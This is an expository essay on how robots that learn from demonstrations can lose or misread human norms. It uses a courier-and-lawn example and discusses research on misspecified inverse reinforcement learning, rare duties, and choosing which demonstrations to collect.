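De Haan and colleagues first train a single network that can act on any selection of the input variables and ignore the rest. The robot then tries different selections, and the method favours those that earn more reward. On the hopping robot and a simpler task of driving up a hill, it found the right variables within tens of runs. On Pong and another video game, it did as well as a policy that had never received the previous action. However, each run needs a score, and an engineer who used only the task reward would teach the robot to ignore a "keep off the grass" sign along with the brake light, because it delivers faster when it ignores the sign.

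In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for a score by varying the system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a variable that really influences the expert. This protects norms, but also any habit the expert really has. Wen and colleagues instead train the network to discard information about the previous action, except where it also helps predict the next action. This improved performance significantly across their tasks without practice runs or further questions to the expert, but the engineer has to know in advance which shortcut to remove.

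de Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in the situations where the selections disagreed most. This worked on the hill and the hopping robot, with far fewer questions than an older method that needed tens of thousands for the hopping robot. It was ineffective on the video games. For norms there is a more basic problem, since a courier who is asked what she would do at the gate will say "take the path" whether she has a norm or a habit. The engineer has to ask her what the robot should do.

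People can also correct a robot while it works. In *I3L* (2026), three operators did this over three rounds as a robot hung mugs. The cumulative share of the time they had to intervene fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. Corrections show where the robot's behaviour bothers someone, which demonstrations can't, but an operator may also correct the robot towards a personal style.

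Varying the demonstrations had the largest effect on the π0 robot. When Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both camera positions, a score for how often the robot relied on camera position fell from 0.6 to 0, and success on new combinations rose from 20% to 75%. Artificially generated views from the other camera position reduced the score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%.

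Adding variety to the demonstrations can fail to help if each variation appears with only one task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own position, success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. To keep a robot from copying the habits of one depot's couriers, an engineer should therefore record couriers from several depots at the same houses. If each depot serves its own street, the robot can't tell a depot's habit from a street's norm, however many depots are added.

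## When do agents discard real norms?

An engineer who tries to keep a courier's habits out of a robot can easily discard the courier's norms too. This can happen even if the courier has no habits, because the demonstrations may contain little evidence of a norm, or the engineer may attribute the behaviour it produces to something else.

### When the polite route is also the quick one

Suppose the walking times are reversed, so the path takes one minute and the lawn takes three. A courier with no norm takes the path on 88.1% of deliveries because it is quicker. A courier whose norm lowers the value of crossing the lawn by 4.197 takes it on 99.8%. Each delivery by the path therefore multiplies the odds that she has the norm by 0.998 ÷ 0.881 = 1.133. Ten in a row multiply the odds by 1.133¹⁰, or only about 3.5.

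In the original example, where the lawn is two minutes quicker, a courier without the norm takes the path on 11.9% of deliveries, and a courier with the norm takes it on 90%. A single delivery by the path therefore favours the norm by about 7.5 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten deliveries provide when the path is quicker.

A stricter norm would hardly help. Even if couriers with the norm never crossed the lawn, ten deliveries by the quicker path would favour the norm by only 3.6 to 1, because people who just want to save time do nearly the same thing. An observer who starts at 5% confidence and wants to reach 95%, like the newcomer in the orchard, would need 48 deliveries without a crossing, compared with three where the lawn is quicker.

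Those 48 deliveries are also enough only if the observer knows the task weight. A courier with no norm and a task weight of 3.1 would also take the quicker path on 99.8% of deliveries, so she could be impatient rather than following a norm. A learner that prefers explanations with fewer norms will infer impatience, and its robot will cross a lawn when that is quicker. Where the lawn is quicker, however, impatience makes detours rarer, so no positive task weight can explain why someone takes the path 90% of the time.

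In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) saw a similar effect with a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. The arm was supposed to keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. When the simulated demonstrator ignored the arm's height above the table, the learned reward still scored well from the start, because movements that served the other three aims could also keep the arm low. The missing preference would matter only in a task where those aims conflict with staying low.

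### A duty that people rarely get to perform

Some norms apply so rarely that the demonstrations may not include them. Suppose couriers must move their vans when an ambulance needs to get past, and this happens on one delivery in 500. A log of 500 deliveries has a 37% chance of containing no example. An engineer who takes the lack of examples as a sign that couriers don't care about ambulances will leave out a real norm.

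The newcomer in the orchard coped fairly well with duties that came up only occasionally, such as cleaning the river. It had more trouble with a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that its average confidence in this duty was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The duty was hard to fulfil because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples, and the newcomer often wrongly concluded that it didn't exist.

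An observer can easily reject a real norm by counting occasions when the agent had no chance to follow it. Suppose a courier who leaves a parcel with a neighbour should tell the resident in person. If the resident is at home, a courier with this duty tells him 90% of the time, and one without it tells him 5% of the time. A courier leaves ten such parcels, and the resident is at home for three of them. She tells him all three times. If the observer knows when he was at home, the evidence favours the duty by 18³, or about 5,800 to 1. But if the observer assumes she could have told him every time, the other seven parcels count as failures. Each failure counts against the duty by 9.5 to 1, so the evidence as a whole is about 1,200 to 1 against it.

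This observer saw what the courier did but misjudged which actions were available to her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can be catastrophic. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan recommend that norm learners distinguish an unintended failure from the absence of a norm. Learners could do this by recording attempts, since a courier who rings the bell and waits has shown that she wanted to tell the resident something.

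### Subtracting the wrong task

With a task weight of one, the courier's total reward is her true task reward plus her normative reward. The engineer infers this total from her behaviour and subtracts the task reward that they assume she has, which leaves:

residual reward = normative reward + true task reward − assumed task reward

Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that soft ground makes crossing the lawn take 5.2 minutes instead of one. The residual for the lawn is then −4.2 − 1 + 5.2 = 0, so the engineer mistakes the norm for part of the task. If the engineer instead leaves a real difficulty out of the task, the residual includes a false norm, like the penalty of 4.2 that soft ground produced in the first courier example.

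Testing the robot on the original deliveries reveals neither mistake. The robot maximises the assumed task reward plus the residual, so the error cancels and the robot behaves just like the courier. When the engineer replaces the task reward with a correct one for a new job, the error stays behind in the residual:

robot's reward = new task reward + normative reward + (old true task reward − old assumed task reward)

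If a robot has learned the norm against crossing the lawn as part of its task goal, it will lose the norm when it is given a new task reward. With a new reward that correctly counts one minute for the lawn and three for the path, it will cross the lawn on 88% of deliveries, when it should cross on 10%.

An engineer could make this mistake without any false beliefs about soft ground. Suppose the company's route planner learned its travel costs from the routes couriers chose. Those costs already reflect the detours round lawns, so subtracting them removes the norm along with the task goal. Measured walking times are safer, but if couriers rarely cross lawns, someone will have to walk across one to time it.

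The task weight multiplies these errors. If a courier gives time a weight of 3, each minute of the engineer's error shifts the residual by 3.

### Explaining the norm away

A wrong model of how the courier makes decisions can also hide the norm. On deliveries of urgent medicines, where each minute counts three times as much, the task favours the lawn by 6, yet she still takes the path 14% of the time. An engineer who hasn't thought of a norm can reproduce this figure by raising the noise level σ from 1 to 3.3. The detours then look like lapses that a robot should avoid. Ordinary deliveries would reveal the error. Noise alone can't make her choose the path more than half the time when the task favours the lawn, and with σ at 3.3 and no norm she would take it on only 35% of ordinary deliveries.

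Short-sightedness can reverse a preference. Suppose the courier can go through a resident's garden gate, which takes a minute to open, or walk past it, which takes no extra time now but adds three minutes at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, using the gate saves 1.7 discounted minutes, but she walks past it 73% of the time. A norm with a penalty of 2.7 for using the gate explains this exactly. So does a discount factor of zero, since she would then ignore the later three minutes. An engineer who attributes her behaviour to short-sightedness will build a robot that plans ahead, and it will use the gate on 85% of deliveries even if the norm is real.

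A false belief can have the same effect. If the engineer decides that the courier wrongly thinks the lawn is boggy, a robot that knows the ground is firm will cross it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises softmax models for leaving out systematic departures from rationality. It favours models of people as making good use of limited time and thought, partly because these models give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. That weighting seems sensible for finding out what someone wants on reflection, but it could lead a learner to discount norms, which people often follow without thinking.

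*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most methods also assume the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change over time. Suppose a new courier hears about the rule only after 50 deliveries. She crosses the lawn on 44 of the first 50 and on five of the next 50. An engineer who pools all 100 deliveries sees that she takes the path 51% of the time and infers a penalty of about 2.0, less than half of what she now feels.

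### Which errors can inverse reinforcement learning tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

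| What the observer assumes about the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | The ranking can be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax, valuing each action as if they will act optimally afterwards | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
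| Softmax, with a bonus for mixing actions | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

None of these models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the looser standard.

Being able to tolerate a wrong noise level is less useful for inferring norms than it looks. Suppose the courier's noise level is 2 and the observer assumes it is 1. The observer then infers a total reward half its true size, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the engineer then subtracts a task reward at full size, so an unknown noise level leads to the same task-weight problem. The true penalty for crossing the lawn is 6.4, but the residual is 4.2. With urgent medicines, the courier's own values favour the path by 0.4, while the robot's reward favours the lawn by 1.8.

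The 2022 results don't distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which point the two rewards have little in common.

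In the doorway example, a tiny error in the discount factor can matter a lot because the theorem allows potentials of any size. With a potential of 10, using a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 gains the robot only 0.1 points each time it passes through. With a potential of 1,000, the same error gains it 10 points, enough to outweigh most norms. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided the true reward meets the restriction. An anchor action is one such restriction. It fixes the potential, so a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward.

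They also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the measure ignores how weak a preference is. Couriers who take the path on 50.1% of deliveries behave almost identically to couriers who take it on 49.9%, but the two groups rank the routes in opposite orders.

### Does a better model give a better reward?

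*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) is more optimistic. It shows that in the worst case, when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a demonstrator can behave almost exactly as the observer assumes and the observer can still get the demonstrator's reward badly wrong. However, the demonstrator constructed to show this departs from the observer's model only at the exact actions in the recordings, which is unlikely in practice.

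Their main result is that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, improving the model reliably helps:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the states the person visits. The number c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again.

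They tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the landing pad's position from their flights. The inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden failures, as the researchers moved the observer's model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards a copy of the players.

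The result is encouraging, but the game has only one unknown number. With several unknowns, the condition is much harder to meet because it has to hold in every state. It fails wherever some part of the reward doesn't affect what people do, as with a duty towards ambulances on an empty street. Averaging over visited states can also make a model look accurate when it is wrong about a duty that rarely comes up. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false.

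More data can't make up for a wrong model of the person. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an algorithm with the wrong model still finds a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

### Biases that reveal a norm

Departures from rationality can also make a norm easier to find. Chan and colleagues find that a short-sighted simulated driver reveals more about its reward than a far-sighted one. They also prove that in some choices a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about their reward, while a softmax demonstrator reveals it completely. Similarly, a courier who never makes mistakes takes the quick path whether or not she has the norm, so only couriers who sometimes cross the slower lawn provide evidence about the norm.

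Chan and colleagues simulated agents with several kinds of bias in small random environments and gave the observer the right model of each bias. With 30 recorded steps, every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses could, at the right strength, reveal more about the agent's reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

A courier's bias can help an observer detect a norm by creating a conflict between the norm and the task. Suppose the lawn takes one minute and the path three, but the lawn leads to a back door where the courier must wait another six minutes at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the path is better for the task by 3.4, so a delivery by the path favours the norm by only 1.03 to 1. If she is so short-sighted that she ignores the wait, the lawn looks better to her by 2, and the same delivery favours the norm by 7.5 to 1. But the observer has to know that she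 is short-sighted, because an observer who assumes she considered the wait will see nothing unusual in her choice and miss the norm.

### Finding the norm before the robot loses it

The most useful thing an engineer can do is to collect demonstrations where the norm and the task conflict. Moderate conflicts work best. The table gives the average factor by which one delivery multiplies the odds of a norm of 4.2, if the courier has it:

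| Difference in walking time | Average factor per delivery |
|---|---|
| Path quicker by 2 minutes | 1.1 |
| Lawn quicker by 2 minutes | 5.0 |
| Lawn quicker by 3 minutes | 6.1 |
| Lawn quicker by 6 minutes | 1.6 |

These are geometric averages, since the factors multiply. When crossing the lawn saves six minutes, she usually does so despite the norm, so her choices look much like those of someone who has no such norm. Choosing houses with lawns of different sizes is also safer than making parcels more urgent, because residents may relax the norm for an urgent parcel.

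Collecting another kind of data in the same environment may not help as much, because most kinds seem to leave similar ambiguities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out something the other doesn't.

The engineer should also calculate the residual under every plausible task reward. Suppose nobody has timed the walk across the lawn. The courier takes the path on 90% of ordinary deliveries and on 55% of urgent ones, when every minute counts double. With a task weight of one, the penalty on the lawn comes out as follows:

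| Assumed time to cross the lawn | Penalty from ordinary deliveries | Penalty from urgent deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 minutes | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 minutes | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 5.2 minutes | 0 | −4.2 |

If couriers have the same norm on ordinary and urgent days, only a time of one minute fits. A time of 5.2 minutes would mean that they have no norm on ordinary days and feel obliged to walk on the grass on urgent ones.

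Ordinary deliveries alone are consistent with any penalty from 0 to 4.2, so the engineer should keep the whole range. The engineer can then use Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule to choose an action without settling on one value. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, recommend something similar when two sources give conflicting rewards because at least one relies on a wrong model. Their algorithm considers a broader range of rewards instead of forcing the two into agreement, although this also makes the robot more cautious.

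The robot can also ask for new demonstrations when people may have neglected a feature of the task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own attention level, which multiplies its weight in the reward. If people pay no attention to a laptop while they demonstrate, their movements look the same whether or not they care about it. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks people to take them into account in new ones. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Asking for more demonstrations without naming it made the reward worse by 0.018, and showing people what the robot had learned before they gave more demonstrations made it worse by 0.016.

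These effects are small, and the task was easier in the study than it would be in practice. The participants already knew all four aims, and the robot always named the right feature. In the simulations, a language model first selected the features worth asking about, which avoided questions about an apple and a fork. The same filter could remove a local norm that the language model fails to recognise, and the robot would then never ask about it.
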